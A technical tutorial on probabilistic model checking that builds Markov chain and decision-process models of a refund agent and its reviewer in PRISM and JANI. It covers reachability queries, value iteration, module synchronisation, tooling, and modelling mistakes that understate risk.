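# Building Markov models of agents and their environments for probabilistic model checking

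## Markov chains, decision processes and what the checker computes

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. The user writes a mathematical description of the system (the model) and a formal statement of what it should or should not do (the specification). A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes whether the model meets the specification, or how probable the specified behaviour is. *Probabilistic Model Checking: Applications and Trends* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the first algorithms for it to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since used the method on airbags, pacemakers, satellites and wireless protocols, mostly with general-purpose tools such as PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset. In recent years much of the work has moved to robots and other autonomous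 systems, where the checker is often used to find a good strategy for the system as well as to evaluate a finished design.

Probabilistic model checking has only recently been applied to software agents built on large language models (LLMs). Such an agent can respond differently to the same request, so it is hard to guarantee that it will never break a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that safety requirements should instead limit the probability of a violation. Only one of the studies it covers sets such a limit, and none runs PRISM-style checks on an LLM agent's plans. Most of the practical experience with probabilistic model checking still comes from protocols, hardware and robots.

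A model checker computes the probability of failure directly, taking into account every possible run of the model rather than a sample, but somebody has to supply the model. The alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures, which works poorly for rare events. If harm occurs in one run out of 10,000, a thousand test runs will show no harm about nine times in ten.

### A Markov chain for a working agent

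The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Time advances in discrete steps, so much of the literature uses the abbreviation DTMC (discrete-time Markov chain). *Probabilistic Model Checking: Advances and Applications*, an earlier chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, formally defines a chain as having four parts: a set of states, an initial state from that set, a table of probabilities in which every row sums to one, and labels, which name sets of states that matter to the user, such as "harm".

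A software agent that carries out a task, such as paying refunds to customers, can be modeled with four states: it is working (w), has made an error that nobody has noticed yet (e), is done (d), or has caused harm (h), for instance by sending money to the wrong person. In this example, the agent starts in w. On each step it finishes the task with probability 0.10, makes an error with probability 0.05, and otherwise keeps working. After an error, a reviewer catches it with probability 0.8, which sends the agent back to w, and misses it with probability 0.2, which leads to h.

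| From | to w | to e | to d | to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (working) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| e (unnoticed error) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d (done) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h (harm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the agent has finished and takes no further steps. The definition still requires every state to have a successor, so a state where the run ends gets a loop back to itself with probability 1.

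The table has the Markov property, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state (and, in models with actions, on the current action). An agent that has been working for fifty steps therefore has the same 0.05 chance of an error as one that has just begun, and a reviewer who has caught three errors is no more likely to catch the next one.

### Reading a specification

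The PRISM query for the probability that this agent ever causes harm is `P=? [ F "harm" ]`. `F` stands for "eventually" (or "future"), so `F "harm"` is true of a run if the run enters a state labelled "harm" at any point. `P=?` is the instruction to compute the probability of such runs. This is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states.

Replacing the question mark with a bound turns the query into a requirement. `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` means that the probability of ever reaching harm is below 0.01, and the checker returns true or false. Both forms use the same calculation, but the number is often more useful to a modeller because "false" doesn't show how far the probability is from the bound.

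Many objectives more elaborate than reachability, including long-run averages, reduce to some variant of it when there is no limit on the length of a run, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out.

### Solving the example by hand

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The path straight from w to e to h has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. This is only part of the risk of reaching h, because infinitely many other paths also lead there. For example, the agent can work for one step first, or for twenty, or make an error, have it caught and then make another that leads to h.

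Equations take care of the infinite sum. Write x_s for the probability of ever reaching harm from state s. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in their tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, set out the general rule:

- x_s = 1 if s is a target state, or if a run from s is certain to reach one;
- x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to a target;
- otherwise, x_s is the average of the values of the successor states, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them.

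Here x_h = 1 and x_d = 0. The zero has to come from inspecting the graph. The weighted average for d would only give x_d = x_d, which is true of any number, and this is why checkers search the graph for such states before they do any arithmetic. Two equations remain:

```
x_w = 0.85 x_w + 0.05 x_e
x_e = 0.8 x_w + 0.2
```

The first equation simplifies to 0.15 x_w = 0.05 x_e, so x_e = 3 x_w. Substituting this into the second gives 3 x_w = 0.8 x_w + 0.2, so x_w = 0.2/2.2 = 1/11, or about 9.1%. From e the probability is 3/11, or about 27%. The specification `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` is therefore false, and the quick estimate of 1% was too low by a factor of nine.

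The same risk can be calculated from how often the agent makes errors and how often the reviewer misses them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains of this shape to recorded runs of LLM agents, uses a classical formula for the expected number of visits to each state before a run ends. For the refund agent, it gives an average of about nine steps of work and 5/11 errors per run. Each error has a one in five chance of getting past the reviewer, so the risk is again 5/11 × 1/5 = 1/11.

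It is useful to keep the reviewer's miss probability as a letter, m. The second equation becomes x_e = (1 − m) x_w + m, and the solution is

```
x_w = m / (2 + m)
```

The 2 reflects the odds in state w, where finishing is twice as likely as making an error. The 0.85 does not appear in the result, so a slower agent with the same odds would be equally likely to cause harm. With no working reviewer (m = 1), the agent causes harm in a third of all runs. Halving the miss probability from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the risk to 1/21, or 4.8%. To meet the bound of 0.01, m has to be below 2/99, so the reviewer can miss at most about one error in fifty.

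### Decision processes and policies

A Markov chain specifies the probability of every transition. Often a modeller wants to leave something unspecified, either because an agent will decide it or because nobody knows how it will turn out. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows this by extending a Markov chain with choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities of moving to the next state. The choice between actions is nondeterministic, meaning that the model assigns no probability to it.

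A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. PRISM's term is "strategy", and older papers also use "adversary" or "scheduler". Fixing a policy removes every open choice and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so the checker can compute reachability probabilities as before. The probability of harm therefore depends on the policy, and the checker reports the largest and smallest values over all policies.

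Suppose the refund agent can send its work to either of two reviewers, one who misses 20% of errors and one who misses 10%, and the model leaves the choice open. For the largest probability of harm, the equation for e becomes

```
x_e = max( 0.8 x_w + 0.2 , 0.9 x_w + 0.1 )
```

and for the smallest, min replaces max. The formula m/(2 + m) already supplies both answers: at most 1/11, if the agent always picks the careless reviewer, and at least 1/21, if it always picks the careful one. In PRISM the queries are `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` and `Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]`. A bound such as `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` changes its meaning slightly on an MDP. According to the PRISM manual it has to hold for all policies, so the checker compares the maximum with 0.01. Even if the second reviewer missed only one error in a hundred, which would bring the minimum down to 0.5%, the specification would still be false.

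A policy may use the whole history of the run or choose actions at random, so there are infinitely many policies. For reachability, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that some policy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the maximum, and likewise for the minimum. A finite model has only finitely many such policies. This simplification fails when the specification includes a deadline. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal within three moves, and the best direction from one cell is east if the robot arrives there after one move and west if it arrives after two.

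### What the checker does with a larger model

For a realistic model, the user writes a compact description, and the checker builds the states from it. The checker starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one step, until it finds no new ones. The resulting model can be very large. A study of the Bluetooth protocol, cited in a survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, analysed Markov chains with more than 10 billion states.

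The same outward search works when the policy is an LLM. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a state to the LLM in natural language, reads an action from the reply, and expands only the states that action can lead to. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain against the safety specification.

Once it has the states, the checker must solve a system of equations, or of inequalities for an MDP. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, gives exact answers in theory, but it often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. PRISM and Storm therefore default to value iteration, which approximates the answer. Value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but *Convex-Analytic View of Query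 Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that it often outperforms general-purpose linear programming on common benchmarks.

Value iteration starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, the value for w is the probability of harm within k steps. For the refund agent, it is 1.0% after two rounds, 5.8% after ten, 8.0% after twenty and 9.05% after fifty, approaching 1/11.

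Since the values approach the answer from below, stopping early understates the risk. Traditionally, the calculation stops when two successive rounds differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation for the refund agent stops at round 23 and returns 8.3%. A tolerance of 0.000001 reduces the error here to less than 0.001 percentage points, but the error can be serious on models that converge more slowly. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived cases. Newer variants compute an upper bound as well as a lower one and stop when the two are close. These variants seem clearly preferable for a safety claim.

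### What the checker leaves to the modeller

When a checker uses a sound method, its arithmetic is rarely the weak point, and checkers have a good record of revealing mistakes in other people's calculations. For example, researchers using PRISM to study a technique for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts found an error in an earlier pen-and-paper analysis. The error had led the analysis to overestimate the circuits' reliability in some cases and underestimate it in others.

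A model checker cannot tell whether the error rate of 0.05 and the reviewer's miss probability of 0.2 are true, because they are inputs. If the agent really makes errors at a rate of 0.10 per step, and so goes on working with probability 0.80, the probability of harm is 1/6 instead of 1/11, and the output would not reveal the discrepancy. If someone types 0.02 instead of 0.2 for the miss probability, the result is 0.99%, and `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` comes out true. That result is correct for the model as entered but not for the intended agent. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, Katoen (2007) warned that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". He added that testing remains an essential complement, since model checking verifies models and not the systems themselves.

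The quality of the answer therefore depends on decisions the modeller makes before the checker runs. The modeller has to choose the state variables, which are the quantities whose values make up the state. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system for monitoring LLM agents, uses variables that cover both the agent and its environment. The refund agent's model has a single variable with four values and does not record how many errors the reviewer has already caught. The modeller also has to decide which uncertain events get probabilities and which remain nondeterministic choices, and then set each probability from data or somebody's judgement. Finally, the modeller has to choose the level of detail, for example whether "working" can be one state, or whether reading a request and issuing a payment are different enough to need separate states.

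## Writing an agent and its environment in PRISM and JANI

The refund agent has only four states, so a modeller could list its transitions in a file that Storm accepts, with a source state, a target state and a probability on each line. Larger models need a more compact description, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give PRISM's own language, JANI and Modest as the usual choices. People write PRISM by hand, while JANI is mostly used to pass models between programs.

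### A single PRISM module

The whole refund agent fits into one short PRISM file:

```
dtmc

const double m = 0.2;   // probability that the reviewer misses an error

module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 unnoticed error, 2 done, 3 harm

  [] s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [] s=1  -> 1-m:(s'=0) + m:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

The keyword `dtmc` declares the model to be a discrete-time Markov chain. The module has one variable, `s`, an integer from 0 to 3 that starts at 0. PRISM variables are normally either integers with a fixed range or Booleans, so the number of states is finite.

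The three lines that begin with square brackets are guarded commands. The condition to the left of the arrow is the guard, and a command can run only in states where its guard is true. The right side lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities, which must add up to one. A prime marks the value after the step, so `0.05:(s'=1)` moves the agent to state 1 with probability 0.05. Variables that do not appear in an outcome keep their values, and `true` stands for an outcome that changes nothing. The last command therefore adds the loops that a Markov chain needs in its end states.

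This style comes from Reactive Modules, a formalism that Alur and Henzinger published in 1999. The order of commands in the file doesn't matter, unlike the order of lines in an ordinary program. At each step, any command whose guard is true can run. All the changes within one outcome happen at once. If x and y are both 0, `(x'=1)&(y'=x)` leaves y at 0, because y' is computed from the old value of x.

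The label "harm" marks the state in which s is 3. PRISM builds a model with four states and seven transitions from this file, and `P=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 0.0909, which matches the 1/11 calculated by hand. Labels cannot appear in guards or probabilities. PRISM also has formulas, which abbreviate expressions that several commands share.

The miss probability is a constant because a modeller will want to vary it. Writing `const double m;` without a value leaves it undefined until the checker runs. The command

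```
prism refund.prism refund.props -const m=0:0.05:0.2
```

then checks the model for every m from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. The risk of harm comes out as 0, 2.4%, 4.8%, 7.0% and 9.1%. PRISM calls such a series an experiment. Undefined constants can also set the range of a variable or the number of steps in a deadline.

A file can attach numbers to states as well, and PRISM calls these numbers rewards even when they count something bad. With the lines

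```
rewards "errors"
  s=1 : 1;
endrewards
```

the query `R{"errors"}=? [ F s>=2 ]` gives the expected number of errors before the run ends. The answer is 5/11, as in the earlier calculation from expected visits.

### Splitting off the reviewer

The single module mixes the agent with its surroundings, so anyone who wants to test the same agent with a different reviewer has to edit the agent's own code. PRISM models usually have one module for each component. A module can read every variable in the model but can change only its own. The reviewer therefore cannot move the agent into the harm state. It has to record a verdict in a variable of its own, and the agent has to respond to it:

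```
dtmc

const double m = 0.2;

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 unnoticed error, 2 done, 3 harm

  [work]   s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [caught] s=1  -> (s'=0);
  [missed] s=1  -> (s'=3);
  []       s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

module reviewer
  v : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 no verdict, 1 caught, 2 missed

  [look]   s=1 & v=0 -> 1-m:(v'=1) + m:(v'=2);
  [caught] v=1 -> (v'=0);
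  [missed] v=2 -> (v'=0);
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

The square brackets now contain action names. `work` and `look` each occur in one module only, so those commands run on their own. `caught` and `missed` each occur in both modules, so the two commands with the same name synchronise, meaning that they run together or not at all.

When the agent makes an error, s becomes 1. The guards on the agent's `caught` and `missed` commands are then true, but neither command can run because v is still 0, which disables the reviewer's matching commands. Only `look` can run. Its guard depends on the agent's variable s, and it sets v to 1 or 2. Exactly one of the two shared actions is then possible. It returns the agent to work or moves it to harm, and the reviewer clears the verdict in the same step.

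The PRISM manual describes this pattern, with one action name for each message, as a simple way to send data between modules. A single name also works if the receiver reads the sender's variable. The agent would have one command, `[reply] s=1 -> (s'=(v=1 ? 0 : 3))`, and the reviewer would have `[reply] v>0 -> (v'=0)`. The agent still reads the right verdict because both updates use the values from before the step.

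The variables s and v have twelve combinations of values, and the model can reach six of them. The probability of harm is still 1/11, but results with a deadline change because a review now takes two steps instead of one. For example, `P=? [ F<=2 "harm" ]` is 0.01 for the single module and 0 for the pair.

### How PRISM combines modules

What happens when commands in several modules could run at once depends on the model type.

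| Commands | In an MDP | In a Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| In different modules, with no shared action name | One runs at a time, and the model leaves open which | One runs at a time, each with equal probability |
| In different modules, with a shared action name | They run together, and PRISM multiplies their probabilities | The same |
| With a shared action name, but another module that uses the name has no matching command whose guard is true | None of them can run | The same |

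One-at-a-time execution is known as interleaving. Two refund agents that work side by side, each with its own reviewer, show its effect:

```
mdp

const double m = 0.2;

module agent1
  s1 : [0..3] init 0;

  [] s1=0  -> 0.85:(s1'=0) + 0.05:(s1'=1) + 0.10:(s1'=2);
  [] s1=1  -> 1-m:(s1'=0) + m:(s1'=3);
  [] s1>=2 -> true;
endmodule

module agent2 = agent1 [ s1=s2 ] endmodule

label "harm" = s1=3 | s2=3;
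```

The line for `agent2` uses module renaming, which copies a module's text and replaces the listed names. Every variable needs a new name in the copy. Renaming can also replace constants, so `[ s1=s2, m=m2 ]` would give the second agent a reviewer with a different miss probability. The commands here have no action names. If they did, the copy would need new ones, or the two agents would synchronise.

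Neither agent has a choice to make, but the combined model has one at every step, because either agent may go next. The maximum probability of harm is 1 − (10/11)², or 17.4%, which is the risk when both agents run to the end. The minimum is 1/33, or 3.0%. A policy achieves it by pausing an agent that has an unnoticed error and running the other agent instead. Once the other agent is done, the policy keeps repeating that agent's loop, so the error never has consequences.

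Real schedulers rarely starve a component forever, so analysts often consider only fair policies, which rule this out. For example, *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds, valid under every fair policy, on the probability that communicating programs avoid deadlock. For the two refund agents, the minimum and maximum over fair policies are both 17.4%.

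If the file began with `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, PRISM would pick one of the two agents with probability one half at each step. That is a claim about relative speed which the modeller may never have intended. Markov chains with several modules therefore usually move in full lockstep: every command in every module has the same action name, and all modules take each step together. Lockstep suits a reviewer whose attention varies while the agent works:

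```
dtmc

formula miss = (tired=1) ? 0.5 : 0.1;

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [step] s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [step] s=1  -> 1-miss:(s'=0) + miss:(s'=3);
  [step] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

module reviewer
  tired : [0..1] init 0;

  [step] tired=0 -> 0.9:(tired'=0) + 0.1:(tired'=1);
  [step] tired=1 -> 0.5:(tired'=0) + 0.5:(tired'=1);
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
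```

In the initial state, the agent has three possible outcomes and the reviewer has two, so the joint step has six. The probability that the agent makes an error in the same step that the reviewer becomes tired is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two events are independent given the current state. The formula `miss` makes the agent's probabilities depend on the reviewer's condition. The risk of harm in this model is 7.5%.

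When modules run in lockstep, each one needs a command for every situation, including when it has nothing left to do. The agent's `s>=2` command lets the reviewer carry on after the agent has finished. Misreading any of these rules can produce a model that PRISM accepts but that describes the wrong system.

PRISM's default is to synchronise every module that uses an action name. With an agent and two reviewers that all contain `take`, all three would have to move at once, which is wrong if only one reviewer is supposed to take the case. The modeller can invent separate names, or add a line such as

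```
system (reviewer1 ||| reviewer2) |[take]| agent endsystem
```

Here `|||` interleaves the reviewers without synchronisation, and `|[take]|` makes the agent synchronise on `take` with whichever reviewer acts.

### Fixing the order of sensing, deciding and acting

An agent usually observes something, chooses an action and then takes it. PRISM has no construct for a sequence, so the modeller adds a variable, called a program counter, that records which stage comes next. Each command tests the counter in its guard and updates it in its outcome.

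In the version below, the refund agent has three stages. It checks whether any work is left, chooses one of the two reviewers from the earlier example, and then does the work.

```
mdp

formula miss = (r=1) ? 0.2 : 0.1;

module agent
  pc   : [0..5] init 0;   // 0 sense, 1 decide, 2 act,
                          // 3 in review, 4 done, 5 harm
  more : bool init true;  // what the agent saw: is any work left?
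  r    : [1..2] init 1;   // chosen reviewer: 1 careless, 2 careful

  [sense]    pc=0 -> 0.9:(more'=true)&(pc'=1) + 0.1:(more'=false)&(pc'=1);
  [careless] pc=1 -> (r'=1)&(pc'=2);
  [careful]  pc=1 -> (r'=2)&(pc'=2);
  [act]      pc=2 & more  -> 17/18:(pc'=0) + 1/18:(pc'=3);
  [act]      pc=2 & !more -> (pc'=4);
  [caught]   pc=3 -> (pc'=0);
  [missed]   pc=3 -> (pc'=5);
  []         pc>=4 -> true;
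endmodule

module reviewer
  v : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 no verdict, 1 caught, 2 missed

  [look]   pc=3 & v=0 -> 1-miss:(v'=1) + miss:(v'=2);
  [caught] v=1 -> (v'=0);
  [missed] v=2 -> (v'=0);
endmodule

label "harm" = pc=5;
```

The two commands with the guard `pc=1` overlap, so in an MDP each is a separate choice. This is the only nondeterministic choice in the model, because only one command, or one synchronised pair, is enabled at every other counter value. The reviewer also reads the counter, so it cannot review work that the agent has not yet done.

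The probabilities preserve the original chain's odds of finishing versus making an error. In one full round, the agent finishes with probability 0.1 and makes an error with probability 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.05, so `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` still returns 1/11 and `Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` still returns 1/21. However, the model has grown to 20 reachable states, partly because `r` keeps its old value after the review, when it is no longer needed.

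The tutorial by Volk and colleagues uses the same device in its model of a children's board game. Players throw a die and then pick fruit or move a raven, depending on the result. The model divides each round into a throwing phase and an acting phase, with a variable that is empty until the die has landed. This separates the random throw from the player's decision. The player only has a decision to make when the die shows a basket, which allows them to pick any fruit.

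### The reviewer's command in JANI

PRISM's language is widely used outside the PRISM tool, but parsing it takes a lot of code. In *JANI* (2017), Budde, Dehnert and colleagues write that most verification tools had their own input language, and that new tools kept adding languages or dialects. Earlier attempts at a standard had little lasting effect because, according to the paper, they were hard to implement, arrived after the established tools had settled on their own formats, or tried to serve too many purposes.

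JANI is meant to be easy for programs to read. It keeps the basic concepts of the PRISM language and writes them in JSON, a common text format for data that most programming languages can already read. JANI's core specification fits on five printed pages.

What PRISM calls a module is an automaton in JANI, and a command becomes an edge. In the single-module model, the reviewer's work was the command `[] s=1 -> 1-m:(s'=0) + m:(s'=3);`. A direct translation looks like this:

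```
{ "location": "loc",
  "guard": { "exp": { "op": "=", "left": "s", "right": 1 } },
  "destinations": [
    { "location": "loc",
      "probability": { "exp": { "op": "-", "left": 1, "right": "m" } },
      "assignments": [ { "ref": "s", "value": 0 } ] },
    { "location": "loc",
      "probability": { "exp": "m" },
      "assignments": [ { "ref": "s", "value": 3 } ] }
  ] }
```

The JANI version contains the guard, the two probabilities and the two new values of s. JANI stores `1-m` as a small tree, with an operator and its left and right parts, whereas PRISM stores it as a string of characters. This makes the JANI file tedious to write by hand, but a program can process it without parsing formulas.

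The entry `location` has no counterpart in PRISM. A location is a named point in an automaton's control flow, and every edge starts at one and leads to others. The translation above needs only one location because the variable s records the current state. A more natural version would have the locations `working`, `error`, `done` and `harm`. The edge would then run from `error` to `working` with probability 1 − m and to `harm` with probability m, and would need no guard or assignments. PRISM models use a variable such as s as a program counter instead of locations. JANI supports both styles, and Budde and colleagues point out that tools can convert one into the other automatically.

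### Synchronisation in JANI

In PRISM, two commands synchronise because they have the same action name. A JANI file instead lists every permitted combination in a table of synchronisation vectors. For the model with separate agent and reviewer modules, the table is

```
"system": {
  "elements": [ { "automaton": "agent" }, { "automaton": "reviewer" } ],
  "syncs": [
    { "synchronise": [ "work",   null     ], "result": "work"   },
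    { "synchronise": [ null,     "look"   ], "result": "look"   },
    { "synchronise": [ "caught", "caught" ], "result": "caught" },
    { "synchronise": [ "missed", "missed" ], "result": "missed" }
  ] }
```

Each row has one entry per automaton, in the same order as `elements`, and `null` means that the automaton does not take part. The action names within a row can differ, so the agent's `caught` could pair with `reject` in the reviewer's automaton.

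The vectors make other patterns easy to state. If there are an agent and two reviewers, and exactly one reviewer should take the case, the rows are `[take, take, null]` and `[take, null, take]`. PRISM's default, where all three move together, is the single row `[take, take, take]`. In a broadcast, one automaton sends and all the others receive. If any of three automata may send, this takes three rows and a declaration that each automaton can always receive.

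JANI also relaxes PRISM's rules about shared data. In PRISM, any module may change a global variable, but not in a command that synchronises with another module. JANI allows such changes and treats two conflicting ones as a modelling error. It can also order the assignments within a step, and it has transient variables, which reset around each step and are not part of the state. With these features, the reviewer's edge could draw a verdict into a transient variable and the agent's edge could read it within the same step. This would remove the variable v and shrink the model from six states back to four.

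JANI covers more model types than Markov chains and MDPs. The 2017 paper lists twelve, including systems with real-valued clocks and hybrid systems, in which quantities such as temperature change continuously. PRISM now handles partially observable MDPs and models with interval probabilities, which are not on that list. A particular tool may not support every type that JANI allows. Storm's documentation lists JANI support for MDPs and for both discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains.

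### Converting and generating models

Few people need to write JANI by hand, and its designers did not expect them to. Storm comes with a converter, and the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of test models, gives a command of this form for it:

```
storm-conv --prism refund.prism --prop refund.props --tojani refund.jani
```

The same collection lists converters from Modest, from Petri nets (a graphical notation for concurrent processes) and from a language for planning problems. A converted model does not seem to take much longer to build. When Budde and colleagues had Storm build four benchmark models from both formats, the JANI versions took at most about 10% longer, and some were slightly faster.

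A model with many similar parts is easier to generate than to write. Momba, a Python library that Köhl, Klauck and Hermanns presented in 2021, builds JANI models for this purpose. The user creates a network of automata and adds locations and edges with ordinary Python code, including loops and functions. Suppose the refund agent has a whole list of reviewers, each with a separate location and miss probability. The following loop, in the style of Momba's *Model Construction* guide, creates all the review edges:

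```
for name, miss in reviewers.items():
    agent.create_edge(
        in_review[name],
        destinations={
            model.create_destination(working, probability=expr("1 - $p", p=miss)),
            model.create_destination(harm, probability=expr("$p", p=miss)),
        },
    )
```

According to Momba's *JANI Models* page, the function `dump_model` then writes the network as JANI, and `load_model` reads an existing file. Momba can also pass models directly to Storm or the Modest Toolset, and it has an engine for stepping through a model's states, which helps find mistakes before running a checker.

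Stormvogel, a newer Python library from the Storm developers' circle, lets users build models without a dedicated modelling language. The user writes one function that lists the available actions in a state and another that returns the possible next states with their probabilities. Stormvogel builds the states from these two functions. Volk and colleagues modelled their board game this way, with about 22,500 states, and also wrote an equivalent PRISM version. They recommend Python to people who already know it, because a dedicated language takes longer to learn. However, the resulting list of states and transitions lacks the structure of variables and modules that a PRISM or JANI file preserves, and some of the checkers' most compact storage methods rely on that structure.

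Generated models also depend on the program that generates them. CONVINCE, a robotics project, translates descriptions of robot software into JANI. The robot's components send each other events, which JANI does not have, so the translator adds a small automaton for each event that holds it until the receiver has processed it. CONVINCE's *SCXML to JANI Conversion* guide describes a case where this fails. One component keeps sending event a, another sends a twice and then b, and the receiver expects a and b in turn. Soon the receiver is waiting for b, while b's sender is waiting for the receiver to process a. The translator now lets a receiver discard events it does not expect.

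Junge and colleagues went further and proved their translator correct. It starts from session types, which describe the order in which programs exchange messages. The proof shows that the generated model behaves exactly as the types prescribe. The translator outputs PRISM code, so generated models do not have to be in JANI.

### Which language to use

PRISM is usually the better choice for a model written by hand. The refund agent takes about a dozen lines, and a colleague can check each command against the system it describes. The model can also be used in other tools. Storm reads almost the whole PRISM language, and the Modest Toolset converts PRISM models to JANI first.

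JANI is the better output format for a program that generates models for several checkers, or models that need clocks, unusual synchronisation or passing of values within a step. If the models only have to work in PRISM, generating PRISM code is simpler. In 2017, PRISM could check a JANI model only after another tool had converted it, and the guide to the modelling language in the current PRISM manual covers only PRISM's own notation.

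The current versions of the two main checkers are PRISM 4.11, from October 2026, and Storm 1.13.0, from May 2026. Storm's Python interface extended its JANI support in March 2026. Both tools also added support in 2026 for UMB (Unified Markov Binary), a shared binary format for models whose states a tool has already generated. UMB is useful for moving a large model between the checkers, but anyone reviewing the modelling decisions still needs the PRISM or JANI source.

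## Mistakes that the language accepts

PRISM reports syntax errors, and by default it rejects any command whose probabilities do not add up to one. It cannot check whether a well-formed file describes the system the modeller intended. The mistakes below all produce valid models, and most make harm look less likely than it is.

### Overlapping guards

In a Markov chain, the guards of a module's commands should not normally overlap. If two of them are true in the same state, PRISM picks one of the commands with equal probability. The PRISM manual gives this example:

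```
[] x=0 -> 0.1:(x'=1) + 0.9:(x'=2);
[] x=0 -> (x'=3);
```

From x=0, the model moves to 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. None of these numbers appears in the file.

This mistake is easy to make when a modeller adds an event without knowing how often it happens. Suppose customers can withdraw a refund request at any time before the agent has finished, and the single-module refund agent gets one more line:

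```
[] s<=1 -> (s'=2);    // the customer withdraws the request
```

PRISM now assigns probability one half to the customer withdrawing at every step. The probability of harm falls from 9.1% to 0.44%, so `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` evaluates to true. The check on probabilities does not catch the mistake, because it applies to each command separately and both commands are correct on their own.

An older edition of the PRISM manual mentions a warning for overlapping guards within a module of a Markov chain, since they often result from user error. A more informative check is to replace `dtmc` with `mdp` and compute both `Pmin` and `Pmax`. The two are equal if no commands overlap. Here they are 0 and 9.1%, because the file doesn't specify how often customers withdraw. PRISM's count of choices also shows the overlap, because the model has four states but six choices, while a proper Markov chain has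 one choice per state.

### Actions that can never happen

The next model describes a coding agent that writes a change to a program and deploys it. One change in ten contains a bug, and a monitor tests each change before deployment.

```
dtmc

module agent
  s   : [0..4] init 0;    // 0 writing, 1 written, 2 tested, 3 live, 4 harm
  bug : bool init false;

  [write]  s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=1)&(bug'=true);
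  [test]   s=1  -> (s'=2);
  [deploy] s=2  -> (s'=(bug ? 4 : 3));
  []       s>=3 -> true;
endmodule

module monitor
  flag : bool init false;

  [test]   true  -> (flag'=bug);
  [deploy] !flag -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=4;
```

PRISM returns a probability of harm of 0. After the monitor flags a bug, the monitor's `deploy` command is disabled, and the agent's `deploy` command is disabled too because it has the same name. The monitor can therefore block deployment in the model. If the real monitor only writes to a log, the agent can still deploy the bug, and the true probability of harm is 10%. Changing the monitor's last command to `[deploy] true -> true;` makes PRISM return 10%.

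The following command asks whether any path leads to harm:

```
prism deploy.prism -pf 'E [ F "harm" ]'
```

If one exists, PRISM prints it. The result for this model is false, which should worry a modeller who built it to study harmful deployments. The same query also catches typos in labels, such as `s=5` for a variable whose maximum is 4.

A misspelt action name has the opposite effect, because the command no longer waits for the matching command in the other module. If the reviewer's module in the two-module refund agent contains `cought` instead of `caught`, the agent can go back to work before the reviewer reaches a verdict. The probability of harm drops from 9.1% to 3.5%. Harm is still reachable, so the query above does not expose the mistake.

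Junge and colleagues protect their generated models with what they call a closure module. For every action that should have two participants but has only one, it contains a command that can never run:

```
module closure
  [caught] false -> true;
  [cought] false -> true;
endmodule
```

With this module added, the refund model gets stuck as soon as the reviewer catches an error, and PRISM reports a deadlock. In a handwritten model, it is usually enough to search for each action name and count the modules that contain it.

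### Stuck runs that count as safe

When no command can run in a reachable state, PRISM by default adds a self-loop with probability 1 and prints a warning. A run that reaches such a state stays there forever and counts as safe unless the state is labelled "harm". The deployment model also has this problem, since in 10% of its runs the agent waits forever to deploy a flagged change.

A forgotten case is another common cause. Suppose the refund agent's reviewer has time for only one review per request. The modeller adds a variable `n` for the number of reviews used and changes the review command:

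```
n : [0..1] init 0;

[] s=1 & n=0 -> 1-m:(s'=0)&(n'=1) + m:(s'=3);
```

No command covers a second error. With m at 0.2, the model gives a 6.7% probability of harm, and another 8.9% of runs get stuck. If a second error in reality goes through without a review, the missing line is `[] s=1 & n=1 -> (s'=3);` and the probability of harm is 15.6%. The model satisfies the specification `P>=0.9 [ G !"harm" ]`, which requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the agent never causes harm, only when that line is missing.

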